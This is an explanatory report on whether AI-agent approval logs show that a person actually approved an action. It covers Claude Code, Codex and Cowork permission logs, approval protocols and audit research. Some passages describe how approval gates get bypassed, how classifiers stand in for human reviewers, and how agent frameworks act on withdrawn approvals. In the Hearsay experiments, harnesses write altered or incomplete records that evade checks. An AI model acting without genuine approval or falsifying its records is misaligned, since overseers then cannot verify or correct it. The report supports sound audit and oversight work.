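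Claude Code's gate has up to six steps. Anthropic sets them out in its documentation for the Agent SDK, a toolkit for developers who build their own agents on Claude Code:

1. Hooks run. These are checks that the developer or the company attaches, and any of them can deny the call.
2. A matching deny rule blocks the call, even if a hook allowed it.
3. A matching ask rule sends the call straight to step 6.
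4. The permission mode may approve the call. The most permissive mode, "bypassPermissions", approves nearly everything that gets this far.
5. A matching allow rule approves the call. Some calls, such as reading a file in the working folder, pass here without a rule.
6. Anything left goes to "canUseTool", a function that the developer writes and that can put the question to a person.

The answer goes back to the harness, which runs the action or refuses it. Claude Code logs the answer as a "tool_decision" event and the completed action as a "tool_result" event with the same identifier. A refused call produces no result event. In Claude Code's own interface, someone who chooses "No" can add a comment, which Anthropic says goes to Claude as the reason for the denial. The decision event has no field for the comment, so an auditor would learn that Meyer refused but not why.

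A call that passes at step 4 or 5 never reaches step 6. Suppose Meyer's company puts its approval screen in "canUseTool", and somebody later adds an allow rule for the refund tool. Refunds will then go out without reaching her, although the screen still works for other actions. One version of the SDK prints a warning about some settings that have this effect, but it doesn't check the allow rules in settings files.

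The order of the rules also differs between products. Docker's *Permissions*, the documentation for another agent product, lists allow before ask, so an action that matched both would presumably run without a prompt, whereas Claude Code would ask.

Developers have reported agents treating routine instructions as permission, so having the harness enforce the approval step is safer than letting the model decide when to ask.

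### Six sources in Claude Code's log

Claude Code's "tool_decision" event contains "accept" or "reject" and one of six sources for the decision. According to Anthropic's documentation, some of these sources have a different meaning in an interactive session than when Claude Code runs in non-interactive mode or another program runs it through the SDK.

| Source | Meaning in an interactive session | Other documented meanings |
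|---|---|---|
| config | A rule, policy, permission mode or earlier choice settled the matter, or the tool counts as safe | The permission request failed |
| hook | A hook returned the decision | None |
| user_permanent | The user chose "Yes, and don't ask again" | SDK and non-interactive: a later call matched the saved rule |
| user_temporary | The user chose "Yes" once, or allowed file reads or edits for the rest of the session | SDK and non-interactive: a later call fell under that permission |
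| user_abort | The user closed the prompt without answering | SDK and non-interactive: someone interrupted the agent while a request was waiting |
| user_reject | The user chose "No" | SDK and non-interactive: the call matched a saved deny rule. Before version 2.1.216: the request failed, or someone interrupted it |

The broadest value is "config", which can mean a company policy, one of Meyer's own rules or a choice she made five minutes earlier. The event doesn't show which. Claude Code logs changes of permission mode separately, which helps a reader tell when prompts were off. The value "hook" is also broad, because a hook can be a script, a request to a web service or another AI model. The web service could forward the question to Meyer, and the log would then record her decision as "hook".

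Claude Code logs from before version 2.1.216 may contain refusals that nobody made. A permission request can fail because the developer's function returns an invalid result, or because the input stream closes while the request is waiting. Claude Code now logs these failures as "config", but earlier versions logged them as "user_reject", the value for a person who chose "No". The meaning of a "user_reject" entry therefore depends on which version wrote it. This phantom oversight was less dangerous than a false approval because the action did not go ahead, but it could still mislead a company that counted rejections as evidence that its staff were paying attention.

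Standing permissions can make automatic approvals look like human decisions in the log. When Meyer chooses "Yes, and don't ask again", Claude Code saves an allow rule and logs the source as "user_permanent". If a later call matches the rule, the source is "config" in an interactive session but "user_permanent" in an SDK or non-interactive session. Suppose she clicks once in March, and a non-interactive job that runs at three every morning matches the rule 40 times a night. By the end of June the log holds thousands of acceptances marked "user_permanent", but she made only one of those decisions herself.

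Anthropic could defend this, because the permission came from Meyer and the field records the source of a decision, not its time. But in interactive sessions, Claude Code uses "user_permanent" to mean a fresh click, while in other sessions it can also mean an old rule. Anyone counting human decisions has to separate the two kinds of session first. Anthropic provides an attribute that shows how a session started, but it is off by default.

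Even then, an SDK event doesn't show whether a person clicked to accept or a rule matched. Claude Code's tracing feature, also off by default, measures how long each call waited for a permission decision, and a wait of a few milliseconds would suggest that a rule made the decision.

Claude Code logs a "user_prompt" event when a person submits a prompt and also when it starts a turn on its own, so the event doesn't prove that a person gave the agent an instruction. The events that follow share an identifier with the prompt. Someone tracing a refund back to its origin could therefore arrive at a prompt that no user wrote. The text of the prompt might show where it came from, but Claude Code leaves the text out of the log by default. A company that writes its own log with the hook for submitted prompts would have the same problem, because that hook also runs on self-started turns, according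 to Anthropic's hook reference.

The six sources don't include a person's name. That comes from the signed-in account, whose email address Anthropic includes in every event when it is available, regardless of what made the decision. An event can therefore list "config" as the source alongside Meyer's address. If the company's monthly report shows only the address and "accept", it will repeat the error in the 14:47 entry, even though the event itself is accurate.

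In some sessions the user fields don't identify who gave the instruction. When people tag Claude in a shared channel through Claude Tag, it works under the organisation's shared identity, and Anthropic warns administrators not to rely on the user fields for those sessions.

Claude Code's count of accepted and rejected file edits is easy to misread in a similar way. The documentation describes the value as a "user decision", but the sources it lists for the count include "config" and "hook", so the total also covers edits that no user considered.

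The default event also records little about the action. A refund tool that the company connected itself appears only as "mcp_tool", and the arguments are missing unless an administrator turns on detailed logging. Without it, Meyer's approval of a €4,800 refund would look the same as her approval of a €5 one. With detailed logging on, the arguments in the decision event can differ from those in the result event, because the permission step can rewrite the call. A reader can compare the two to see both the proposed call and the one the software ran.

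This format would probably record the timer's approval of Meyer's refund as a person's decision. Suppose the developer writes "canUseTool" so that it messages her, waits 15 minutes and returns "allow". Claude Code receives a valid answer with no sign that a timer produced it. None of the six sources is meant for a program that answers through this function in a person's place, so Claude Code's log would probably repeat the developer's mistake by giving the event one of the "user" values.

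### When another model approves

Cowork is Anthropic's agent for tasks in the Claude desktop app. Like Claude Code, it has an auto mode, which users see as "Automatically approve". In this mode, a second model, called a classifier, checks the agent's actions. Anthropic describes the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode as a substitute for a human approver.

Anthropic's documentation for Cowork explains that a decision by the classifier has the source "config". A further field, "classifier_verdict", then contains one of four values:

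- "allow", if the classifier approved the call
- "block", if it blocked the call
- "no_verdict", if it ran but gave no usable answer
- "unavailable", if the check could not run or finish

Cowork denies the call if there is no verdict or the classifier is unavailable. This is a sensible fallback because a failure stops the action and the log usually gives the failure as the reason. The exception is a check that fails partway through, which can also be recorded as "block".

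The drawback is that "config" now covers both a rule that always allows a certain tool and a model's judgment of one particular email. Anthropic's *Monitoring*, a June 2026 version of the same page, listed the six sources but no classifier field. A company that built its dashboard from that version would now be counting a model's judgments as settings.

Cowork also follows the SDK's convention for standing permissions, so its log can show "user_permanent" for a call that only matched a saved rule, even when the person who saved the rule is at the computer.

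Codex's event is simpler. According to OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*, it records whether the call was approved or denied and whether the decision came from "config" or "user". Codex gives an approval for the rest of the session its own value, "approved_for_session", whereas Claude Code can log such an approval as "user_temporary", the same value it uses for a single "Yes".

Codex users can also send eligible approval requests to an automatic reviewer instead of answering them. Neither of the two original sources correctly described the reviewer's approvals, so on 19 March 2026 a developer at OpenAI added a third. The change, in gabec-openai's *core-agent-ide/codex-rs/otel* (2026), logs these approvals as "automated_reviewer" and keeps "user" for people who approve directly. OpenAI's guide still mentioned only the original two in May, so an administrator who relied on it would not have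 known to look for the new value.

Codex's solution is easier to use because someone who filters the log by source gets the right answer without knowing about a second field. Cowork's keeps more information, including whether the classifier failed. A single format could have both advantages.

OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes how the company itself uses these logs. When security software reports that Codex did something unusual on a computer, the logs help explain what was going on, and an AI agent helps sort through the alerts. Investigators need to know whether a person allowed the action, so a misleading record of the approval's source could lead them to the wrong cause.

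### Accept, decline and cancel

An agent often uses tools on other companies' servers, which may need to ask the user a question during a task. The Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, provides a message for this. The server sends its question, and the user's software displays it and returns one of three answers.

"Accept" means that the user explicitly approved and submitted her answer, and "decline" means that she explicitly refused. "Cancel" means that she dismissed the question without making a choice. The protocol's examples include closing the window, pressing Escape and the browser failing to load.

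Keeping "cancel" separate from "decline" prevents a technical failure from looking like a refusal, a mistake older versions of Claude Code made. But "cancel" still covers both a user who read the question and closed it and one whose browser never displayed it, so Meyer's company couldn't tell from a "cancel" whether she saw the request.

An "accept" can also include values the user didn't choose, because the protocol recommends filling in a form's defaults before the user sees it. The user still has to submit the form, so an "accept" is better evidence of a decision than the pre-ticked box in *Planet49*, but it doesn't show that the user noticed each value.

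For passwords and payment details, the server has to send the user to a web page instead of using a form. Under the protocol, "accept" then means only that the user agreed to the interaction, not that the interaction is complete. Logging this answer as "payment approved" would record an approval before the user had seen the payment page, which she might close without paying.

The three answers are meant to come from a user, but software can give them too. Runloop's *Type Alias ElicitationHookSpecificOutput*, part of the documentation for a developers' toolkit, describes a hook that lets a program accept or decline these requests. When the hook accepts, it returns the same "accept" that the protocol defines as a user's explicit approval. The server that sent the request has no standard field showing whether a person or a program accepted it. The protocol is stricter about identity. It forbids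 servers to rely on a user identity supplied by the client software unless they verify it, because someone could have forged it.

### Purchases when nobody is present

A shop or bank has a practical reason to record whether a customer approved a particular purchase, since she may later dispute the charge. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a standard for purchases by AI agents, makes this distinction. Its *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two modes. In "Human Present" mode, the user sees the final order and approves it and the payment. In "Human Not Present" mode, she approves a set of limits and leaves, and the agent later completes a purchase within those limits.

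Both modes use mandates, which are digitally signed statements of what the agent may buy and how much it may pay. If the user is present, her key signs the final mandate. If she is absent, her key signs the limits and the agent's own key signs the final mandate. In that case, the shop receives both documents and must check that the order falls within the limits.

This is a better record of a standing permission than Claude Code's "user_permanent". Under an AP2-style system, Meyer would sign one document for her January rule, and the agent would sign another for the June refund. A reader could see that she had approved the rule and that the agent had applied it. The specification also recommends that such permissions expire as soon as the task allows, and prohibits a language model from running the approval screen.

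If the shop can't confirm that an order meets the limits, it can return an error that brings the user back to approve the purchase herself. A purchase can therefore begin in one mode and end in the other, and the final signature shows which mode applied.

AP2's weak point is who holds the key that signs for the user. In one arrangement in its *Flow Examples*, the agent provider signs on the user's behalf with its own key. The provider is supposed to show the user the details and authenticate her, for example with a fingerprint, before it signs. But the signature proves only that the provider signed. If a fault in the provider's software approved the order when a timer ran out, the shop would still receive a valid "Human Present" mandate.

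Banks and card networks can receive a simpler version of the same information. *Agent Payments Protocol AP2*, documentation from the payment processor Worldline, describes a payment mandate that records whether a human was present without revealing what was in the basket. PayPal describes it the same way. Both name the other mandates differently from version 0.2. A bank can use this flag to treat the two kinds of purchase differently, but it can't check from the flag alone whether anybody was there.

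### What happens when nobody answers

*AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon Web Services (AWS), advises companies to set a time limit on approval requests, because otherwise an agent may wait indefinitely for a reviewer who is away. When the limit expires, the workflow can notify a second reviewer, refer the request to management or apply a safe fallback, typically blocking the action. If Meyer's company had followed this advice, the customer would have waited longer for her €4,800, but the log would not have contained a false approval.

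After a timeout, the name shown in the log depends on where the timer runs. In AWS Step Functions, a service for running workflows, the workflow pauses and issues a token. A separate approval application shows the request to the reviewer and, once she answers, returns the token with a success or failure message. If Step Functions runs the timer, a timeout sends the workflow down a separate path, which a reader can distinguish from an approval. If the application runs the timer, it can respond to a timeout with the same success message it sends when a reviewer clicks to approve.

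Step Functions could not detect the difference, because the application holds the credentials and reviewers don't normally contact the service directly. AWS therefore recommends keeping the application's log alongside the workflow's history. The log should include the reviewer's identity, the times of the request and the response, and any escalation. Those two times would help check Meyer's refund only if the application left the response time empty when she did not respond. If it filled in 14:47, the extra log would appear to confirm the false entry.

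For some agents on Amazon's Bedrock service, AWS leaves timeouts to the application. A company that uses them has to decide what happens when nobody answers an approval request and how the log records it.

Microsoft's access reviews can treat silence as approval. In its default mode, Anthropic's Agent SDK denies a call that needs approval if the developer has provided no way to approve it. OpenAI lets Codex users reject whole categories of request automatically. These two kinds of automatic denial are safe, but neither prevents a developer from adding a timer that approves requests automatically.

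AWS is similarly cautious about standing permissions. It accepts them for routine operations if each is limited to a specific command, resource or set of parameters, and if the company can review and revoke it. It advises against permissions that cover every future operation of a given type, because these remove human oversight from all of them. By that standard, Meyer's "do not ask again" for one wholesale customer needs at least a limit on the amount.

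### Running the same case with "Approve" and "Reject"

A log can correctly record the right person's answer even when the software doesn't follow it. In *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, published in November 2026, Bangjie Deng and colleagues tested for this by running each case twice. The two runs were identical up to the decision, which was "Approve" in one and "Reject" in the other.

The approved run has to carry out the action, because otherwise a broken workflow would appear to respect every refusal. The rejected run must not carry out the action, although the workflow may still record the refusal or tell the customer about it. The researchers judged the result by what the software did, not by what the agent reported. For example, they checked whether it had cancelled an order in a simulated shop.

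The study applied the method to public workflows for n8n, an automation tool. It selected 100 from an archive of 5,606, looking for approval paths that could be interpreted. In 33 of these, the paired runs did not finish. Two more were excluded at the check on the approved run, and six because the pairs were not comparable. After "Reject", 55 of the remaining 59 workflows withheld the action and four carried it out.

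Three of the four workflows never checked the human's answer. One sent a reply to a customer, one queued a video for production and one published a social media post. The fourth entered its rejection branch, but that branch wrote "Status=Approved". The researchers changed "Approved" to "Pending", and the workflow then passed.

This last workflow is a real case of a log recording the wrong status. All four workflows had a visible approval step, so an auditor who checked only for that step would have passed them all.

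Deng and colleagues also tested software frameworks for building agents and found the opposite failure, in which approved actions did not run. CrewAI omitted 336 of 672 approved actions, while all 672 rejected ones stayed blocked. It had stored the approvals correctly, but when a workflow with parallel branches or a routing step resumed after a pause, CrewAI did not schedule the approved action again. After the researchers fixed the scheduling, all 672 approved actions ran.

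The result shows that this version of CrewAI had a reproducible fault, and that a correctly stored approval did not guarantee that anything would happen next. The figure of one half is not the share of all approvals that CrewAI loses, because the runs repeated 42 proposals under different conditions chosen to test pausing and resuming.

Google's Agent Development Kit lost approvals in a different way. The researchers had an agent propose two order cancellations and approved both. When the two approvals arrived together, only one cancellation went through. This happened in each of three tasks and with all three AI models in the study. When the approvals arrived separately, both cancellations went through. An auditor who saw only the two approvals might wrongly report that both orders had been cancelled.

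Agno, an AI agent framework, acted on approvals that no longer applied. A user approved a bank transfer on condition that a reserve stayed in the account, and another payment then used up the money. Agno made the transfer anyway in all four relevant cases with each model. It also made transfers after the user had withdrawn her approval, because it acted on the earlier confirmation before processing her new message. A log could accurately record that she had approved these transfers, but it would be misleading if it omitted the condition or the withdrawal.

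The models themselves made fewer mistakes. In 300 paired cases, they completed 293 of the approved tasks and carried out none of the rejected actions. In some of the seven unfinished tasks, the agent asked again about something the user had already approved. In one, it had found a price difference and asked the user to confirm it, which seems reasonable.

These tests can show that a fault exists but not how common it is. Four failures in 59 is 6.8%, with a 95% interval of roughly 3% to 16%, but that interval is valid only if the sample is close to random. The researchers chose workflows with readable approval paths, and some public workflows may be examples that no company uses. They also intercepted calls to the outside services, so nobody received the messages.

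The failure counts also leave out cases in which a timeout determined the result, so they don't measure how often silence is treated as approval. Meyer's workflow could pass both runs, since it would pay the refund if she pressed "approve" and stop if she pressed "reject". Her company would need a third run, in which nobody answers, to find that the workflow pays the refund after 15 minutes and records that she approved it.

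## What an approval log can and cannot prove

Meyer's company could answer doubts about its log by making it "tamper-proof". Similarly, a draft internet standard for AI agents (Kasselman and colleagues, 2026) would require audit records to be tamper-evident, meaning that a reader can detect later changes.

### What sealing a log protects

The usual method is a hash chain. A hash function turns any text into a short string called a hash. Changing one digit of the text gives a completely different hash, and nobody has a practical way to find another text with the same hash. In a hash chain, each log entry contains the hash of the entry before it. If somebody later changes Meyer's refund from €4,800 to €480, the hash of the changed entry no longer matches the one stored in the next entry.

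Someone who controls the whole log could change the refund and then recompute every later fingerprint. The company can guard against this by regularly giving the latest fingerprint, called a checkpoint, to an outsider such as its auditor. Each fingerprint depends on every entry before it, so the checkpoint would expose a change to any of them.

A digital signature adds evidence of who produced the text. The signer uses a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that text. *Auditable Agents* (2026) ranks logs on a scale from unprotected, through append-only and hash-chained, to signed. Only two of the approaches it surveyed had any tamper-evident or cryptographic protection.

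These methods protect integrity, meaning that nobody has altered the stored entries. A chain can't establish completeness, meaning that every event was recorded. If the workflow pays a refund without logging it, there is no entry to protect. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a system that seals agent logs and stores checkpoints on a blockchain, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. A chain also doesn't make an entry true. When the timer runs out and the workflow writes "approved_by: j.meyer", the chain preserves that false entry as reliably as a true one.

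Numbering the entries helps a little, because a jump from 16 to 18 shows that entry 17 is missing. In *HANSARD* (2026), recorders outside the agent number events at five points, including calls to the model and to tools. But an action that bypasses those points never gets a number, so it leaves no gap.

### An email with no permission behind it

A seal can't show that a log is complete or true, so an auditor has to ask which records could. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) uses the hypothetical example of a firm that says "a person approves every external email" its AI agent sends. The paper argues that nobody can check this claim until the firm has specified four things: the policy, the actions and period covered, the records that would settle the claim and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict.

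They rewrite the statement as a claim that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 complied with version 3 of policy P-7. Before the agent sends such an email, P-7 requires a signed-in person to approve a grant, which is a permission that specifies the recipient and the attachment's fingerprint. A separate authorization server issues and logs the grants. The agent keeps its own log. Every external email must pass through the mail gateway, which logs deliveries.

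The claim is "supported" if the evidence shows that the records captured every such email and that each one met the policy. It is "contradicted" if the records show that at least one email broke the policy. If the breach is a missing grant, the log that should hold the grant must also be complete for the relevant period. In every other case the claim is "undecidable", and the auditor names the missing record.

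| What the auditor finds | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Only the agent's settings, which include an approval step | March claim undecidable: settings don't show what the agent sent |
| One email for which all three logs agree on recipient and attachment, with a grant approved four seconds before delivery | This email met P-7, but the March claim needs the same for all the others |
| One email with a confirmation in the agent's chat interface, but no grant in a complete server log | March claim contradicted |
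| One email with no grant in the agent's log, sent in an hour for which the server's log is lost | Undecidable for this email |
| A signed agent log that lists three emails, while the gateway delivered four from the agent's account | Undecidable for the fourth email: a person may have used the same account |

The email with a confirmation but no grant is closest to Meyer's refund. On 6 March the agent sent an attachment to a press address. The agent's interface had logged a confirmation under the account of a user called Alvarez, and the gateway logged the delivery, but the authorization server had no grant for the email. Under the draft by Kasselman and colleagues, such confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization", and the software must tie them to a grant from the server.

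The verdict means only that the email broke P-7, which requires approvals to be given through the server. Alvarez may well have read the email and clicked "yes", in which case a person did approve it and the firm's original statement was true of that email. If the policy had accepted a click in the chat window, the verdict would have been "undecidable", because only the agent's own interface recorded the click.

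### Two worlds with the same log

Zhao and colleagues prove that a more skilled auditor would face the same difficulty. They assume that the audited party (the agent and the team that runs it) may omit actions from its records but never invents them. They also assume that independent writers, such as the mail gateway, accurately record whatever passes through them, and that the audited party can't alter those records. Finally, they assume that any approval an independent writer records from a signed-in account came from the account's holder.

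Suppose an auditor has only the log of Meyer's workflow. Meyer may have pressed "approve" at 14:47, or she may have been away from her desk when the timer ran out. The log entry is the same in both cases, so any fixed rule for reading it must return the same verdict. "Supported" would be wrong if she was away, and "contradicted" would be wrong if she pressed the button. A rule that is never wrong can therefore only return "undecidable".

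Guessing doesn't solve this problem. *Post-Audit Mirage* (2026) applies the same argument, which it describes as standard, to the decision whether to deploy an AI agent, and allows the rule to use chance. Suppose a rule accepts Meyer's entry with probability *p*, rejects it with probability *q* and abstains with probability *r*. These probabilities are the same in both worlds because the evidence is the same. The rule is wrong with probability *p* if she was away and *q* if she clicked. Since *p* + *q* = 1 − *r*, the larger of the two is at least (1 − *r*)/2. An auditor who abstains 20% of the time will therefore be wrong at least 40% of the time in one of the worlds.

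The proof rules out certainty about whether Meyer or the timer approved the request, but an auditor can still have good reason to believe it was one rather than the other. The workflow sent Meyer the request at 14:32, and the log shows the approval exactly 15 minutes later. If she answers at random moments within the 15 minutes, only about one in 15 of her answers would fall in the last minute, whereas every timeout would. An auditor who knew about the timer would rightly suspect it, and a run of such entries would leave little doubt. This argument is only probabilistic, and it would fail if the timer fired after a random delay.

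Zhao and colleagues use the same argument to derive three conditions for supporting a claim about an agent. The first is coverage, which means the evidence must rule out an unrecorded violation. An auditor who reads only the agent's log can't rule one out, because the agent could have sent another email without a grant and not recorded it, and the log would look the same.

The second condition concerns authorization. If the policy requires a person to approve each action with its details, an independent record must show that approval and those details. Otherwise the records would be the same if she had approved a €48 refund, or none at all. Kasselman and colleagues' minimum list of audit fields includes the action and the authorization decision but not details such as the recipient or the amount, so a log could include every field on the list and still not show what, if anything, she approved.

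The auditor must also check completeness separately from integrity, because leaving out an email doesn't invalidate any signature, chain or checkpoint on the entries that remain.

Refuting a claim is much easier than supporting it. A single email without a grant contradicts the March claim if the server's log is complete, even when other records are missing. But the claim isn't supported even by a thousand emails with valid grants if the agent could have sent another by an unrecorded route. Even if all three conditions are met, the company also needs something like a gateway that no email can bypass.

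The contradiction involving the email to the press depends partly on the assumption that the agent's log contains no invented entries. The gateway shows that an email left, but the evidence that the agent sent it comes from the agent's own log. An organisation has little reason to invent a breach of its own policy, but a software fault could still create a false entry.

### What a second record adds

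*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested how far people and AI models can trust the log that an agent's harness writes. The study examined the source code of 16 agent frameworks, including Codex but not Claude Code, whose source is not public. In all 16, only the harness wrote the record. Thirteen kept nothing designed for an outside auditor, and the other three kept an append-only log that the software wrote about itself. A language model made these judgments, and a model from another company also found no framework whose record an outsider could check without trusting the software.

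They then gave one harness a hash chain and made it write false records. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs, as the theory predicts.

A harness can also lose content without anyone interfering. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepts one tool call at a time. When the model sent several at once, the harness rejected them and prompted the model to send only one, but it recorded neither the model's message nor the rejection. Because of this and one similar fault, calls were missing from the records of 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5. Everything in those records was accurate, and nothing in them showed that calls were missing.

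For the main experiment, five harnesses ran 14 programming tasks. The researchers copied 115 of the resulting records and changed one thing in each copy, for example turning a failed test into a passed one. Three AI models and 20 people then judged whether records had been altered, without seeing the original and the copy side by side.

| Reader | Altered records called altered | Unaltered records called altered |
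|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| People (majority of three) | 37% | 10% |

Gemini caught the most alterations, but only by also flagging two in five genuine records. The same models named the fault in the programmer's code in 74% to 91% of runs, so an auditor could easily assume they would also notice a false record. Newer models may be better at detecting alterations that leave some trace, but no reader can detect an alteration that leaves no trace.

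The researchers also kept a second record, outside the harness, of every message between the harness and the model, every process the harness started and every file that changed. Software then compared the two records. The harness had left out anything that appeared only in the second record, and had made up or changed anything that appeared only in its own.

In the cleanest test, Dai and colleagues fixed the comparison rules before the runs. The software found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records, though it did find SWE-agent's missing calls. In an earlier test, it found 109 of 115 alterations. It also flagged 37 of the 115 unaltered records under the exceptions named beforehand, which fell to one after the researchers added more exceptions.

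The second record had weaknesses too. When the researchers asked a model to invent entries that would escape the check, it succeeded by repeating a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the record. A stricter check that counted each genuine sentence only once stopped this. The weakness would be serious in an approval log, where every genuine entry uses much the same words.

In another experiment, the harness sent the model a false report that a failed test had passed, so the record of their messages contained the same false report. The process log showed the failure in all 11 cases because it had stored the test program's failure code.

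None of this tested human approvals. The researchers ran the three consumer products with every confirmation answered in advance. Their second record also would not have included a manager's click, because the click goes from her screen to the harness without passing through the model or starting a process. To check the 14:47 refund, the company would need a separate system that records the answer where Meyer gives it.

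### When the independent record is wrong

A separate system still records only which account gave an approval. Zhao and colleagues assume that an approval from a signed-in account came from its holder, but people share passwords. Hassidim, Korach and colleagues surveyed 299 medical staff for *Prevalence of Sharing Access Credentials in Electronic Medical Records*. According to Medical Xpress' *Sharing passwords is widespread among medical staff* (2017), 73.6% had at some point obtained a colleague's password. This figure doesn't show how many log entries carry the wrong name, and other workplaces may differ.

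*Persisting workarounds in Electronic Health Record System use*, an interview study at a hospital, found that most staff denied sharing their logins, while five members of the support team said it happened. One physician thought it might happen when a busy colleague gets a call about a patient's medicine and answers, "Just fix it, I'm busy." A passkey, which ties the login to a device instead of a password, makes sharing harder. Kasselman and colleagues recommend passkeys for users who approve an agent's access, but a passkey doesn't stop someone from using a workstation that a colleague left unlocked.

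Independent systems can also fail to record events. Microsoft's customers rely on its audit log to show who opened which document, but heise online's *AI assistant* describes how the log for a time left out some of the files that the Copilot assistant had read. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218* dates the fix to 17 August 2025 and says that Microsoft reportedly chose not to notify customers. Datadog, a monitoring company, found that the log was also missing administrative changes to agents built in Copilot Studio. Microsoft fixed this, and a retest in October 2025 found all the events in the log. In later tests, two kinds of change appeared only occasionally or not at all, and Microsoft's engineers could not reproduce the fault.

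A gap in the log could lead an auditor to make a false accusation. If the authorization server had failed to log a grant that Alvarez approved, the email to the press would appear to break P-7, and the rule would wrongly return "contradicted".

The company can test the server's log by sending approvals through it and checking that they all appear. If 300 test approvals all appear, the company can be 95% confident that the log loses fewer than 1% of approvals like these, by the same calculation as for planted errors. Datadog's experience suggests repeating the test after every update, since a log that passed once can fail later.

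### A well-formed record can be false

Organisations often rely on a simpler check of a record's form, like the one the EU's content moderation database runs on its fields. In *Record Sufficiency*, Amadeus Brandes tested this kind of check, called schema validation, on three fictional decision records, such as one for releasing an image for an advertising campaign. Brandes made 164 copies of the records, each with one defect. Validation rejected all 51 copies that lacked a required section but accepted the other 113, which each had an emptied field, a missing specialist field or a contradiction between fields, such as a rule that relied on evidence the record didn't list.

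Brandes designed the defects and knew what the schema checked, so 51 out of 164 doesn't show how many errors validation would catch in practice. A more telling result is that the schema accepted a record whose claim, rule, reasons and way to challenge the decision were all blank. Three further checks, which Brandes designed for the purpose, caught the remaining defects.

But all four checks accepted a complete record that was false. In the original, reviewers had disagreed about how to label an item in a dataset, and Brandes rewrote the dissent as agreement. The checks test whether a record follows a set of rules, and both versions do. The change could be detected only by comparing the record with something outside it, such as the log of the software the reviewers used to vote.

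Another version accurately recorded a wrong decision. Under one rule, a change to a clinical trial mattered if it came after patients had started to enrol, but the system applied the rule to a change made before then. The software checks didn't catch the error, but a reader could find it by comparing the two dates in the record. A complete and accurate record is therefore useful to someone challenging a decision, even though its format can't show that it is accurate.

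Brandes also read 25 real statements of reasons from the EU database, one from each of 25 platforms. A language model graded them and Brandes checked the grades. In 18 of them, no free text explained why the item broke the rule, and under a stricter reading that rose to 24. One statement passed the database's checks with "VIDE", French for "empty", in the required field for the facts of the case. Another passed with a note that the team didn't know the date of the content and had copied in the date of the decision so that it could upload the statement.

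Staff have reasons to fill in records this way. Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025), in *Accountability Capture*, surveyed 100 people who work with algorithmic systems. Of these, 58 said record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of the 58 called the changes positive. Respondents described some co-workers becoming more careful about documenting their work. But 23 of the 100 said employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping. One described people changing information in bulk so that it met their performance targets, then changing it back after the audit.

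Chappidi and colleagues list things staff may do, from adjusting the timing of entries to falsifying them, but the survey doesn't measure how common these are. *Record Sufficiency* overstates the survey's evidence when it cites the list as something respondents described. The respondents also came from an online panel, and most had five years' experience or less.

Sealing the log would help detect the bulk changes, because the altered log would no longer match a checkpoint from before the audit, but it would not help when an employee enters a convenient value in the first place.

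### What the approver understood

Suppose Meyer signs each approval with a key that only she can use, an independent system records it, and every refund must pass through that system. Her company can then prove that she approved a particular refund for a particular amount, but not that she understood what she was approving.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) says that existing methods can prove that the holder of a key signed something, but that proving she intended the particular result remains an open problem. The gap is widest when a person approves a general goal. If Meyer signs "resolve this complaint" and the agent decides to pay €4,800, her signature is genuine, but she may never have thought of that sum. The paper argues that more cryptography can't solve this problem. It suggests asking a person again before important actions, or formally proving that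 the action falls within the original instruction.

Asking Meyer again would connect her signature to the right refund, but she might still sign without reading. Cryptocurrency users have this problem even though their signatures are technically valid. According to *What I Sign Is Not What I See* (2026), wallet software prompts people to approve operations they rarely understand, and a single uninformed signature can irreversibly give away what they own.

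A record can sometimes show that an approver could not have known something. If the approval screen displayed only an amount and an order number, and the log kept a copy of it, Meyer could not have learned from the screen that the customer had already received a replacement. If the screen did mention the replacement, the log would show that she could have read about it, but not whether she did or whether she realised that it made the refund unnecessary.

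## A record format for approvals in agent deployments

A log can accurately record whether Meyer acted on a refund, what was on her screen and what happened next, but it cannot show that she understood the refund. The EU's AI Act requires the makers and users of some AI systems to keep logs, but lets them decide most of what the logs contain.

### What the AI Act requires

The Act's main duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and Annex I covers AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Neither covers refunds, so Meyer's company probably has no logging duty under the Act, though a company whose agent screens job applicants probably does.

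Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The log must cover events that help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the product after sale, and check how it works in use (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12*). An approval could be relevant to all of these, but these general requirements don't mention approvals, so a programmer can't learn from them whether an expired timer needs its own entry.

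The article is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces in camera footage with a database. The log of such a system must record when each use started and ended, the database used, the input data that produced a match, and who verified the result. Article 14, on human oversight, requires this verification. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the organisation using the system may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if lawmakers consider it disproportionate.

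The Act comes closest to an approval record here, but it requires only identities. The log need not show what each person concluded, when, or what she saw. Software that copied two names from the duty roster would produce a log in the right form. Even two correct names wouldn't show that the checks were separate, because one officer might have seen the other's answer before giving his own.

For other high-risk systems, Article 14 requires a design that lets the people in charge of oversight override the system's output, stop the system, and remain aware that they may rely on it too much. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers, the organisations that use a system, must assign oversight to people with competence, training, authority and support. An organisational chart doesn't prove this, according to an article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.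 The article calls for a named reviewer, her decision authority, the conditions under which she steps in, an escalation route and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. Of these, the 14:47 entry contains only a named reviewer.

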